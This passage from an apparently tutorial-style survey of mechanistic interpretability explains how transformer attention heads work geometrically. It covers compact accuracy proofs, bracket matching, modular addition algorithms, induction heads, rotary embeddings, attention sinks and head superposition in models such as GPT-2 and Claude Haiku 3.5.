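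Kadem and Zheng describe two other difficulties in tests that remove a head. First, setting the head's output to zero can put the rest of the model in a state that never occurs normally, so some researchers use the head's average output instead. Second, two heads may do the same job, in which case removing either one has little effect but removing both does serious damage. Similarly, a wrong explanation of one head can leave accuracy unchanged because another head supplies the answer.

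Average accuracy also hides rare failures, as in the "+" task, so the analyst should measure accuracy on the rare cases separately.

### Proving a bound

A replacement test uses a sample of inputs and either removes the unexplained parts or replaces them with zeros or averages. A proof covers every input, and the analyst assumes that the unexplained parts take the values that would reduce accuracy the most. If the model would still answer 70% of sequences correctly under that assumption, its true accuracy is at least 70%.

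One valid proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model, and it quickly becomes impossible as sequences get longer. A shorter proof has to treat many sequences together, and the explanation can justify doing so. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and ran them on their models. The table lists five, with the amount of computation rounded to a power of two.

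| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the model's workings | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The split between attention and copying | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Larger numbers also get more attention, whatever the query | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Low-rank | The score table is also a size direction plus a small remainder | 4 million | 67.5% |
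| Quadratic | The same, but without multiplying out the remainder | 2 million | 31.6% |

The cubic proof fixes the largest number and the last number. Each remaining number then adds a separate amount for or against the correct answer, so the worst sequence repeats the most harmful number. Gross and colleagues therefore only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

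The sub-cubic proof uses the fact that attention depends mainly on size. Numbers far enough below the largest get little attention, so the proof can treat them as one group and assume that each has the most harmful value in the group. This removes another factor of the vocabulary size. But the proof has to count a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest for the assumption to work. Close numbers are common, with at least one between 1 and 5 below the largest in 28% of random sequences.

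The low-rank proof computes the scores along the size direction exactly and bounds the rest. This saves no computation with only 64 numbers, but it does with larger vocabularies, because the computation needed to handle the queries and keys grows in proportion to the vocabulary size rather than its square.

The proofs also work for longer sequences. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%.

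### What a bound says about the explanation

The best of the short proofs guarantees 95.3%, but this isn't evidence for the size direction, because the proof doesn't use it. Better evidence comes from applying the same proof to different models. The low-rank proofs gave higher bounds for models whose score table was closer to a single direction. For one family of these proofs, the ratio of the first two singular values accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. A more accurate explanation therefore tends to give a better guarantee for the same amount of computation.

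A bound can also be low because of how the proof is done. Suppose two terms depend on the same number. For one value of that number the terms are 10 and −10, and for another they are both 0, so they always sum to 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each term separately adds 0 and −10 to get −10, even though those two values never occur together. Separating out the shared part before taking the worst case avoids this. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the explanation is the same.

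*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. Comparing grades is fairest when the explanations use the same proof technique.

### Why small errors add up

The quadratic proof's guarantee is less than half the low-rank proof's, even though the unexplained part of the score table is small. After Gross and colleagues removed the size direction and the other simple parts they could find, the remainder was a product of four matrices that look like noise. In one model, this remainder changes the difference between two scores by at most 0.33, about as much as a quarter of a step in size would. But finding that figure requires multiplying the matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid.

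The table shows what several methods can guarantee for the same remainder. I have divided the errors by $\sqrt{32}$ to match the scores above.

| Method | Largest possible error | Equivalent steps in size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Use the largest singular value of the product | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the four matrices' largest singular values | 7.6 | 6 |
| Multiply the four matrices' Frobenius norms | 483 | 390 |

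An error of 390 steps is too large to be useful when the numbers only go up to 63. A more careful method reduces the error to 1.0 if some of the matrices can be multiplied together, and to 17 otherwise.

The true error is small because the noise mostly cancels. If 64 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 8. But unless we can rule out all the errors having the same sign, the proven bound must be 64. Each further multiplication by an unexplained matrix repeats the problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise cancels, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst one.

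According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later researchers obtained useful bounds for models that do modular addition and related operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. But people wrote those proofs by hand, which makes the method hard to apply to larger models. A less ambitious option is to prove a statement only for inputs close to a given one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for statements about attention, for example that the top keys stay the same under any small change to the input. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a single heatmap, but it doesn't cover distant inputs.

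### Matching brackets with almost any attention

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues against interpreting attention patterns at all. Its models predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )". The obvious method is to attend to the last bracket still open, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do so.

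Wen and colleagues prove that a model with two layers doesn't need this pattern. They assume that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and its depth of nesting. Once a pair of brackets has closed, it has no bearing on what follows, so its two contributions in the second layer have to cancel:

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\, u_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\, u_{\text{close}} = 0$$

Here $u$ is a bracket's value vector after the centring step of layer normalisation. Equal attention to every token satisfies this condition if the vectors for an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket are exact opposites. After "( [ ]", the square brackets cancel and only the "(" remains, which determines that the next closing bracket must be ")". If several brackets are still open, their depths identify the one opened last. Models with attention fixed to be equal across all tokens reached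 over 99% accuracy.

Attention patterns also varied widely among models that could learn them freely. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starts and compared their patterns on one string by summing the squared differences between attention weights. The average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy.

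These results show that whether a model has a tidy pattern does not reveal how it solves its task. Another theorem shows that two models that do different things can share any one weight matrix, so the same caution applies to interpreting weights.

The reply is to look at more of the model, and Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict work that analyses whole circuits. For example, their own condition implies that the score difference between an opening bracket and its partner is the same for every closing-bracket query. In query-key space, the line between the two keys is therefore perpendicular to the line between any two such queries. The difference also has to compensate for the lengths of the values, so if the opening bracket's value is twice as long, the closing bracket needs twice the attention. An analyst who measured keys and values together could find this rule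 even in models with very different heatmaps.

Some of the variety may also come from imperfect solutions. The trained models did much worse on strings about 16 times longer than those in training, and models that violated the condition more tended to do worse. Adding a loss term that favoured balance improved accuracy on long strings. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output to a simple encoding of type and depth, the average difference between patterns fell from over 2 to 0.24.

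### Two algorithms for the same sum

Plots of embeddings can be ambiguous in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. Many models arrange the numbers in circles. Earlier research had found that a model can add two numbers by adding their angles on such a circle, an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. This requires multiplying coordinates of the two inputs, which attention makes possible.

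The other algorithm, the Pizza, averages the two vectors and finds which line through the centre contains their midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies towards 9, on the same line but on the other side of the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints are all at the centre.

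Zhong and colleagues could tell the Pizza and Clock algorithms apart because each implies different behavior for the whole model. In the Pizza algorithm, the output for the correct answer gets weaker as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, while in the Clock algorithm it doesn't depend on the distance between them. The Pizza algorithm is also symmetric in its inputs, so a small change to either embedding should affect the output in the same way. A model with attention fixed to be equal matched the Pizza algorithm on both tests. The similarity between the effects of its two inputs was 99%, compared with 33% in a model with ordinary attention.

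They then kept one circle of the equal-attention model's embeddings at a time and compared its outputs with each algorithm's formula. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation, but the Clock formula explained 75%. A wrong explanation can therefore account for most of the variation in a model's outputs, so a high percentage is hard to interpret without a competing explanation to compare it with.

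With one circle, this model reached only 33% accuracy because of the opposite pairs. Three circles with different spacings raised accuracy to 91%, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. An analyst who found only one circle would have the right algorithm but miss how the model gets most of its answers right.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed learned attention into the equal-attention design, models switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, with wider models switching later. Only 34% of the one-layer models that solved the task had circular embeddings. A model can therefore solve the task without a circle, and finding a circle is not enough to identify the algorithm, although tests on the whole model can identify it.

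### When to call an explanation finished

Few explanations will come with a proof, but an analyst can reasonably expect the following:

- The explanation predicts attention weights on new inputs, including rare ones and ones where a rival explanation predicts something else.
- Scores rebuilt from the named directions have the right differences between keys, and the analyst reports how much is left over.
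- Moving a key along a named direction moves attention, and a random change of the same size does not.
- The explanation covers the value vectors, including their lengths and whether they cancel.
- The model keeps its accuracy when the predicted attention replaces the real attention, and loses it when equal attention does.
- The analyst has checked whether another head does the same job.
- The explanation holds for several models trained from different seeds, or the analyst says which parts of it vary.
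- Any proven bound comes with the length of the proof and the assumptions it uses.

By this standard, the explanation that Mahajne and Moldwin give of the "+" model still lacks other seeds and interventions.

The number of seeds needed depends on how rare an alternative solution the analyst wants to catch. If one run in five produces a different solution, an analyst who trains five seeds will miss it about a third of the time, and one who trains 14 will miss it about 4% of the time. Models with nearly equal losses can differ in their geometry, as those of Gupta and colleagues did, so the analyst has to repeat the geometric tests on each model instead of just comparing losses.

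## What stops the method working as models grow

In a larger model, the plots may not suggest any explanation to test. Every score is still a dot product, so the positions of a head's queries and keys still determine where it attends. But those positions depend on more of the context, and a single head accounts for less of what the model does. Findings from small models may not carry over either. Gupta and colleagues, for example, could not reproduce one such trend in most public models.

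### Keys that describe other tokens

In a one-layer model, a key depends only on its own token and position. In the later layers of a larger model, the residual stream also contains what earlier heads copied into it, so a key can encode a token other than the one at its position.

The best-known example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer attention-only models. If the current token has occurred before, the head finds what came after it and predicts the same again. After "Aunt Sally … Aunt", for example, it raises the probability of "Sally". This takes two heads:

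1. A first-layer head attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's identity. The residual stream at "Sally" now also contains "Aunt".
2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its key at "Sally" mainly from the copied part. Its query at the second "Aunt" represents "Aunt", so the two match. The head attends to "Sally" and copies it.

Let $C$ be the product of the first head's output and value matrices. Ignoring positions and other heads, the residual stream at position $j$ is about $t_j + C\,t_{j-1}$, and the induction head computes

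$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx t_i^\top W_{QK}\, t_j + t_i^\top W_{QK}\, C\, t_{j-1}$$

The second term compares the current token with the token before the key, and in an induction head it is the larger of the two terms.

The keys therefore group by the previous token. Suppose a text contains "red fox", "red car", "old fox" and "old car", and the head puts the keys of words after "red" at (1, 0) and the keys of words after "old" at (0, 1). Each group then contains one "fox" and one "car", and both words have the same average key, (0.5, 0.5). If the analyst colours the keys by their own token, the plot seems unrelated to the words. Colouring them by the previous token gives each group a single colour.

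When keys for the same word lie far apart, they may depend on the word's context as well as the word itself. An analyst can check this by changing the preceding word, which leaves the key unchanged in a one-layer model but moves it in an induction head.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. To find out which earlier head supplies the keys, they multiplied the two heads' matrices and compared the size of the product $W_{QK}C$ with the sizes of its factors. A large ratio means the later head reads from directions the earlier head writes to. A software bug affected their first published diagram of these ratios, but the principle is sound and requires only the weights.

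Larger models match more abstract properties in the same way. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The key-side feature that contributes most to this attention score represents a line break after an "ee" sound. Many of the relevant keys belong to line breaks, so colouring by token would give those keys the same colour whatever sound came before them.

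In another head, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", gave 0.87 of its attention to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at "a". The later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. Listing the tokens that this head attends to would not have explained its attention to "a".

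Tracing such a history is possible, but the number of routes grows quickly with depth. At each layer, information can stay where it is or pass through one of the heads. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 13 choices per layer and about 138 billion routes through ten layers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoid this by learning a set of features for the residual stream at every layer and tracing only one layer at a time. But the steps through the feed-forward networks are then no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

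### Scores that change with distance

Most plots in the earlier sections assume that a query and a key have one score, whatever the distance between them. Rotary position embeddings break this assumption, because their rotations make the score depend on how far apart the two positions are:

$$\sqrt{d}\; s_{ij} = x_i^\top W(\Delta)\, x_j, \qquad W(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R(\Delta)\, W_K, \qquad \Delta = i - j$$

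Here $R(\Delta)$ rotates each pair of coordinates by its own speed times the distance. In the usual design, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian. If a query and a key both equal (1, 0) before the rotation, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them afterwards:

| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
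| Fastest pair | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | −0.95 |
| Slowest pair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

An ordinary plot works well for the slowest pair until the text is thousands of tokens long. It becomes misleading almost immediately for the fastest pair, because the query and key coincide in the plot but point in nearly opposite directions when they are three tokens apart.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, measured which pairs Gemma 7B uses. Its heads have 256 dimensions and therefore 128 pairs. A pair's contribution to a dot product is at most the length of its query part times the length of its key part. On average, both lengths were greatest in the slow pairs, although the first and last layers also made some use of the fast ones. Either length alone would depend on the choice of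 basis, but both were large in the slow pairs, so the model probably does use those pairs most.

The heads that relied on fast pairs attended by position. In the first layer, one attended to the current token and another to the previous one. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head can do this as precisely as required. To attend to the previous token, it gives every token the same key and uses that key, turned by one step, as every query. The rotation then lines up each query with the key one position back. Before the rotation, all the keys in such a head lie at one point and all the queries at another, so a plot of them can lack structure even when the attention pattern is perfectly regular. Plots of the rotated vectors have a different problem, because each group of keys spreads out into an arc or a full circle.

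With rotary embeddings, it is better to plot each pair of dimensions separately. The attention score is a sum of two-dimensional dot products, one per pair, so each pair can be drawn on a flat plot, and the analyst can rotate the keys to match any distance. A 64-dimensional head needs 32 such plots, but most may be unimportant if the head uses only a few pairs.

Even slow pairs turn too far in long texts. Llama 3 can read 128,000 tokens, over which the slowest pair would make about two full turns if the model's designers had not reduced the usual speeds. Barbero and colleagues also tried leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated in models with 2 billion parameters. Perplexity fell slightly on one dataset, from 4.463 to 4.441, and hardly changed on the other. Unrotated pairs would also help an analyst, because one plot of them would hold at every distance.

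### Measuring the effect of position from the weights

Bento splits the query-key matrix of a rotary head into a fixed part, $W(0)$, and a positional part, which contains whatever the rotation changes:

$$W(\Delta) = W(0) + P(\Delta), \qquad P(\Delta) = W_Q^\top \big[R(\Delta) - I\big] W_K$$

The measure $\rho$ compares the sizes of the two parts at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model reads:

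$$\rho = \text{average over } \Delta \text{ of } \frac{\lVert P(\Delta)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W(0)\rVert_F^2}$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm. For example, a model that reads 4,096 tokens might have a two-dimensional head whose query and key matrices are both the identity. If the head's only pair turns at the fastest speed, $\rho$ is about 1.9, and at the slowest speed it is about 0.02. Any change of basis that preserves the scores at every distance also preserves $\rho$.

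Induction heads match content, so Bento expected them to have low $\rho$. To find these heads, he measured how strongly each head performed induction on repeated random sequences. In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean that heads with lower $\rho$ always performed induction more strongly.

| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation with induction | Ten strongest induction heads lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
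| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | −0.74 | the lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | the lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | the lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | −0.59 | the lowest 30% |

The measure therefore narrows the search for induction heads without running the model on any text, but it can't identify them, because many other heads also have low values. As Bento stresses, it measures how much a head can respond to distance, not how much it does on real inputs. The norms count every direction in the residual stream equally, including directions that real tokens hardly use. The fixed part is also just the matrix at distance zero, which for a fast pair isn't typical of other distances.

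A $\rho$ of zero would mean the rotation has no effect at the distances tested. The head could still depend on word order through its inputs. An induction head does this, because it relies on an earlier head that had to use position to find the previous token.

Bento also tried using $\rho$ to choose which heads of Mistral-7B to adjust with a method for extending a model's context. On short texts, adjusting only the half of the heads with the highest values gave a perplexity of 12.9, compared with 19.4 for adjusting every head. But the unadjusted model had a perplexity of 7.6, so the result is stronger evidence about the ranking of the heads than about any practical benefit.

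### Attention that selects nothing

In many heads, most queries attend to the first token, whatever it is. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having an attention sink if the first token gets over 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL had one. With random tokens as input, the figures were still 91% and 70%, so the sink hardly depends on what the text means.

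In LLaMA3-8B, the first token has a very long residual-stream vector from an early layer onwards, with most of its length in a few coordinates. Normalisation keeps those coordinates large and shrinks the rest. The key matrix then maps the result to a key that is shorter than the other tokens' keys but lies at a much smaller angle to the queries.

A key with a short length can still get most of the attention if its angle with the query is small. Suppose a query's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$ is 3, and the first token's key has length 4 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query. Its score is 3 × 4 × 0.8 = 9.6. Fifty ordinary keys with length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 each score 3, so the first token gets 94% of the attention. If one of the ordinary keys had a cosine of 0.5 instead, it would score 15 and its token would get over 99% of the attention.

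The first key therefore sets a threshold. In a two-dimensional plot, an analyst can draw the query's level line through this key, and any key beyond the line gets more attention than the sink. If no key lies beyond the line and the sink has most of the attention, no other key matches the query well. Elhage and colleagues describe the first token as a resting position for their induction heads, which attend to it when the current token has no earlier copy.

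Attention on the sink also moves little information, because the first token's value vector is short, like the separator's in BERT. To test whether this value matters, Gu and colleagues gave each head of a small model an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero, so that attention to it added nothing to the head's output. The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, the first token was the sink in none, and the loss stayed about the same. When the fixed value was long instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token.

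The most likely cause of attention sinks is the rule that attention weights sum to 1, which gives a head no direct way to attend to nothing. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. In a one-billion-parameter model, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In a smaller model, dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum brought the sinks back.

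*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax transformers need sinks, based on tasks in which the right output depends on a trigger. The claim may not hold for every task. In the bracket models of Wen and colleagues, for example, a head can also ignore tokens whose values cancel. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes that model's sinks to a single circuit.

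Gu and colleagues found attention sinks even in Pythia-14M, so size alone doesn't create them. But a large model has many specialised heads, and most of them probably have nothing to retrieve at most positions. A sink usually appears as a dark column at the left of the heatmap. The first key can lie so far from the others that it takes up one of the PCA axes. Leaving it out of the PCA frees that axis, and its threshold can be drawn separately.

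### More keys to outscore

The same query and key can have the same score in a short text and a long one but very different attention weights. Suppose the best of $n$ keys scores $D$ above the worst. Every other key then adds at least $e^{-D}$ times as much as the best key to the softmax's denominator, so

$$A_{\text{best}} \le \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-D}}$$

The second column of the table gives this limit when no key scores more than 10 below the best. The third gives the smallest range of scores that would allow the best key to get 90% of the attention.

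| Number of keys | Highest possible weight for a range of 10 | Range needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 16.0 |

The best key reaches these limits only if all the other keys share the lowest score. In practice some score higher, so the best key gets less attention. In Adler's construction with random 64-dimensional keys, for instance, a key that gets 64% of the attention among 1,000 keys would get under 2% among 100,000.

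As in Hahn's theorem, fixed parameters and inputs of limited size keep a trained model's attention scores within a fixed range. The largest attention weight any key can receive therefore approaches zero as the text gets longer.

An analyst can test whether extra keys are drawing weight away from the best key by adding irrelevant text and recomputing the scores. If the gap between the best key's score and those of the other original keys stays the same while the best key's weight falls, the added keys are responsible. A geometric explanation for long texts therefore has to include the number of keys and the approximate distribution of their scores, which a plot of a few hundred points won't show.

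*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, by Veličković and colleagues, examines this loss of sharpness. It shows that a lower temperature always concentrates attention, which suggests one remedy, lowering the temperature as the text gets longer. In Adler's example, halving the temperature would raise the best key's weight among 100,000 keys from under 2% to about 92%. But a lower temperature can't help if the wrong key scores highest, and it may harm heads that are supposed to spread their attention.

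Another remedy is to let each query attend only to a window of recent tokens, which limits the number of competing keys but excludes earlier tokens. Using a sigmoid instead of a softmax stops other keys from reducing the best key's weight, but it protects the head's output less, because 100,000 small weights can still add up to more than one large one.

Competition between keys also limits the tools used on large models. Kamath and colleagues can break any one score into contributions from pairs of features, but they can't yet automatically find which other keys mattered, so explaining why a head didn't attend elsewhere still takes manual inspection. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher than B. An analyst who examines one query and one key at a time would miss this rule.

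### Several jobs in one head

The obstacles described so far make a head harder to view, but they don't invalidate the explanation of it. An analyst who knows about them can choose better colours, rotate the keys, mark the attention sink and count the competing keys. A more basic problem arises when a head is the wrong unit to explain.

In Claude Haiku 3.5, the head that attends from the end of a year to its "1" also attends from later parts of a long word to earlier parts, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. Luger and colleagues had first studied only the line-break behaviour. An explanation based on that alone could have passed every test on line breaks and still missed most of what the head does.

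In this case, plots of the first few principal components of the queries, the keys and the head's outputs each separated the three behaviours into clusters, so the head could have a separate explanation for each cluster. Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which an analyst constructs three heads that each perform one behaviour and checks that together they reproduce the original. Nobody has yet reported passing this test for this head.

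An analyst can check whether a head does several jobs by collecting examples from ordinary text instead of prompts written for one task. Separate clusters in these examples suggest separate jobs, but *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* found that several properties can also overlap within one head.

### One job in several heads

The reverse case is harder because no single head contains the explanation. It can arise from the limitation described at the start, where one head that links "keep" with both "in" and "at" has to promote "mind" and "bay" together. Two heads could handle one phrase each, but suppose the model must also continue "keep them up" with "late". The invented numbers below show how much each head attends to "keep" and how much this changes the scores of three possible next words.

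| Current token | Attention in head 1 | Attention in head 2 | "mind" | "bay" | "late" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| at | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| up | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When only head 1 attends to "keep", it mainly promotes "mind", and when only head 2 does, it mainly promotes "bay". When both do, these effects cancel and "late" becomes the top prediction, so two heads handle three phrases. An analyst who plotted only head 1 would find the queries of "in" and "up" grouped together and conclude that the head promotes "mind" after both. That would be correct about the head's output, but the model predicts "late" after "up" because head 2 also attends to "keep".

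Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* reports that small one-layer models learn arrangements of this general kind, called attention superposition. The researchers trained the models on sequences with more conflicting phrases than heads, and the models spread each phrase over at least two heads. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes another way heads can share work. Each head usually gave nearly all its attention to one important token. In two-head models, the heads ranked the tokens in opposite orders, so each could attend to a different one when two important tokens were present. In a plot, the same two keys would lie in opposite orders along the two heads' queries.

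It is less clear whether real language models do this. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for indirect evidence in an 18-layer model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer with 100,000 learned features. Each feature could move between positions using a mixture of several heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

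A similar experiment suggested that heads in different layers share work. Jermyn and colleagues learned features for the value vectors of two layers together, which took about half as many active features as learning them for each layer separately.

These results fit attention superposition, but they would also fit a simpler arrangement in which several heads do recognisable parts of the same job. Jermyn and colleagues present the work as preliminary. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of a behaviour that can be understood only by looking at several heads together.

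There is better evidence that large models use many heads for one job. Kamath and colleagues studied Claude Haiku 3.5's prediction of "Sally" after "Aunt Sally … Aunt". To prevent it, they suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles in the keys of between 3% and 10% of all the model's heads. The model then named other aunts. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect. They suspect that when those patterns aren't frozen, later heads start attending to "Sally" after an earlier head stops.

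Switching off one of these heads might therefore change nothing, which is the difficulty Kadem and Zheng describe. The main sign that heads share a job is that switching off any one of them has a small effect, while switching off the whole group has a large one. The analyst then has to explain the group, by adding up the heads' outputs and finding out which heads respond when another changes. Nothing rules this out in principle, but there is no reliable way yet to find the right group.

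### Matches that need many dimensions

Even a head with a single job may have no short geometric explanation. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps select the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it seems to do the broader job of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud without clusters.

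The features behind the head's scores differed between kinds of text. A correct-answer feature mattered in multiple-choice questions, but entirely different features mattered in classification tasks and dialogues. The features most similar to the correct-answer feature in the head's keys were nearly perpendicular to it in the residual stream, and the key matrix brought them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single function, but they can't describe that function precisely enough to test the guess.

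Even simple tasks can involve several matches at once. In "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", Kamath and colleagues found that the current "Mary" matches a key feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. The heads also have a general preference for names. A plot of any one of these matches would be correct but explain only part of the attention score.

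Jermyn and colleagues tried to break attention scores into many such matches, each comparing tokens along a single direction, but they couldn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of matches active at once. About 1,000 features, all related to induction, accounted for nearly all the accuracy they did achieve, and adding more hardly reduced the error. The training method may have been the cause, but they suspect that one direction per match is too few. Luger and colleagues hope that most matches need only two to six dimensions, which an analyst could still examine on a few plots. If some need nearly all of a head's 64 or 128 dimensions, the positions of the queries and keys would still determine every score, but no small set of plots could summarise them.

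## Geometric explanations in large language models

A large language model has too many steps to check by hand, but an analyst can pick one quantity that the model represents and study the attention heads that use it. The clearest geometric explanations so far involve ordered quantities, such as a token's position or the number of characters in a line. For properties without a natural order, such as whether an answer is correct, researchers have mostly split attention scores into contributions from learned features.

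### The position helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 learns one vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token embedding. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 coordinates. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) plotted the learned vectors on their first three principal components, which hold about 90% of the variance, and found that they form a helix. He left out position 0, which is an outlier. The helix was clear in eight of the nine versions of GPT-2 he plotted and much less distinct in GPT-2 XL.

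The token embeddings of GPT-2 small lie mostly outside these three dimensions. Adding a token embedding to a position embedding therefore keeps the two largely separate, so an analyst can study the position part by itself.

Gibson (2025) found that the position vectors vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions. This may help the model work with LayerNorm, which rescales the whole residual-stream vector. If the position vectors lay along a straight line, later positions would need longer vectors, and the rescaling would make them harder to tell apart.

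### Finding the previous token

Many heads in GPT-2 small attend mainly to the previous token, and induction heads depend on some of them. A reader of Yedidia's post suggested that a head could attend a fixed number of tokens back by rotating the position part of its queries or keys. Rotating each query back by one step would align it with the key of the previous position.

This would work, but a small turn selects a position only weakly. If the helix takes 360 positions to complete a full turn, neighbouring positions are 1 degree apart. The table gives the dot products in this case for queries and keys of length 1, ignoring the helix's lengthwise direction.

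| Key | Query turned back by one step | Query turned forward by a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.9998 | 0.000 |
| 1 back | 1.0000 | −0.017 |
| 2 back | 0.9998 | −0.035 |
| 3 back | 0.9994 | −0.052 |
| 10 back | 0.9877 | −0.174 |

If the scores are 63 times these numbers, the one-step turn gives the previous token less than 10% of the attention, because its neighbours score almost as highly. After a quarter turn, the query points along the curve towards later positions, and the scores of neighbouring keys differ by about 1.1. As in the "+" model, the latest visible token scores highest, and here that is the current token. If the head also lowers the current token's score enough to exclude it, the previous token gets 67% of the attention and the one before it gets 22%.

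GPT-2 small's early previous-token heads follow the second plan. In one layer 2 head, attention scores rise towards later positions but drop sharply at the current token. The head produces this drop by lowering the score of any token that resembles the current one, so it makes mistakes when the same token occurs twice in a row. A circle alone would also give high scores to tokens more than half a turn back, but the head can use the helix's lengthwise direction to lower those scores.

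The learned position vectors are not precise enough to explain this behaviour. Averaging them in groups of ten gives ten neighbouring tokens the same position vector, yet the heads still find the previous token. The heads get the missing precision from the causal mask, which lets early heads add position information to the residual stream.

To isolate this information, one can run the model on a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtract the average vector. The result is a second helix in nearly the same three dimensions as the first. Averaging the second helix in groups of ten severely disrupts the layer-2 head.

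A head in layer 4 is by far the most precise of these previous-token heads, giving the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Averaging the second helix barely affects this head, which mostly reads the output of earlier previous-token heads. It therefore depends on the helix only indirectly, and a plot of the helix would not explain its attention.

This head also affects the model's predictions. In one prompt, GPT-2 small assigned a 99% probability to "turtle" after "ninja", as the two words had appeared together earlier in the text. Redirecting the layer-4 head so that "pirate" appeared to follow "ninja", and doubling its output, changed the probabilities to 65% for "pirate" and 26% for "turtle". Without the doubling, redirecting the head had little effect, perhaps because other heads supply the same information.

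### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width. Claude Haiku 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024, can continue such text with line breaks in the right places. Its input tokens don't include character counts, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word fits.

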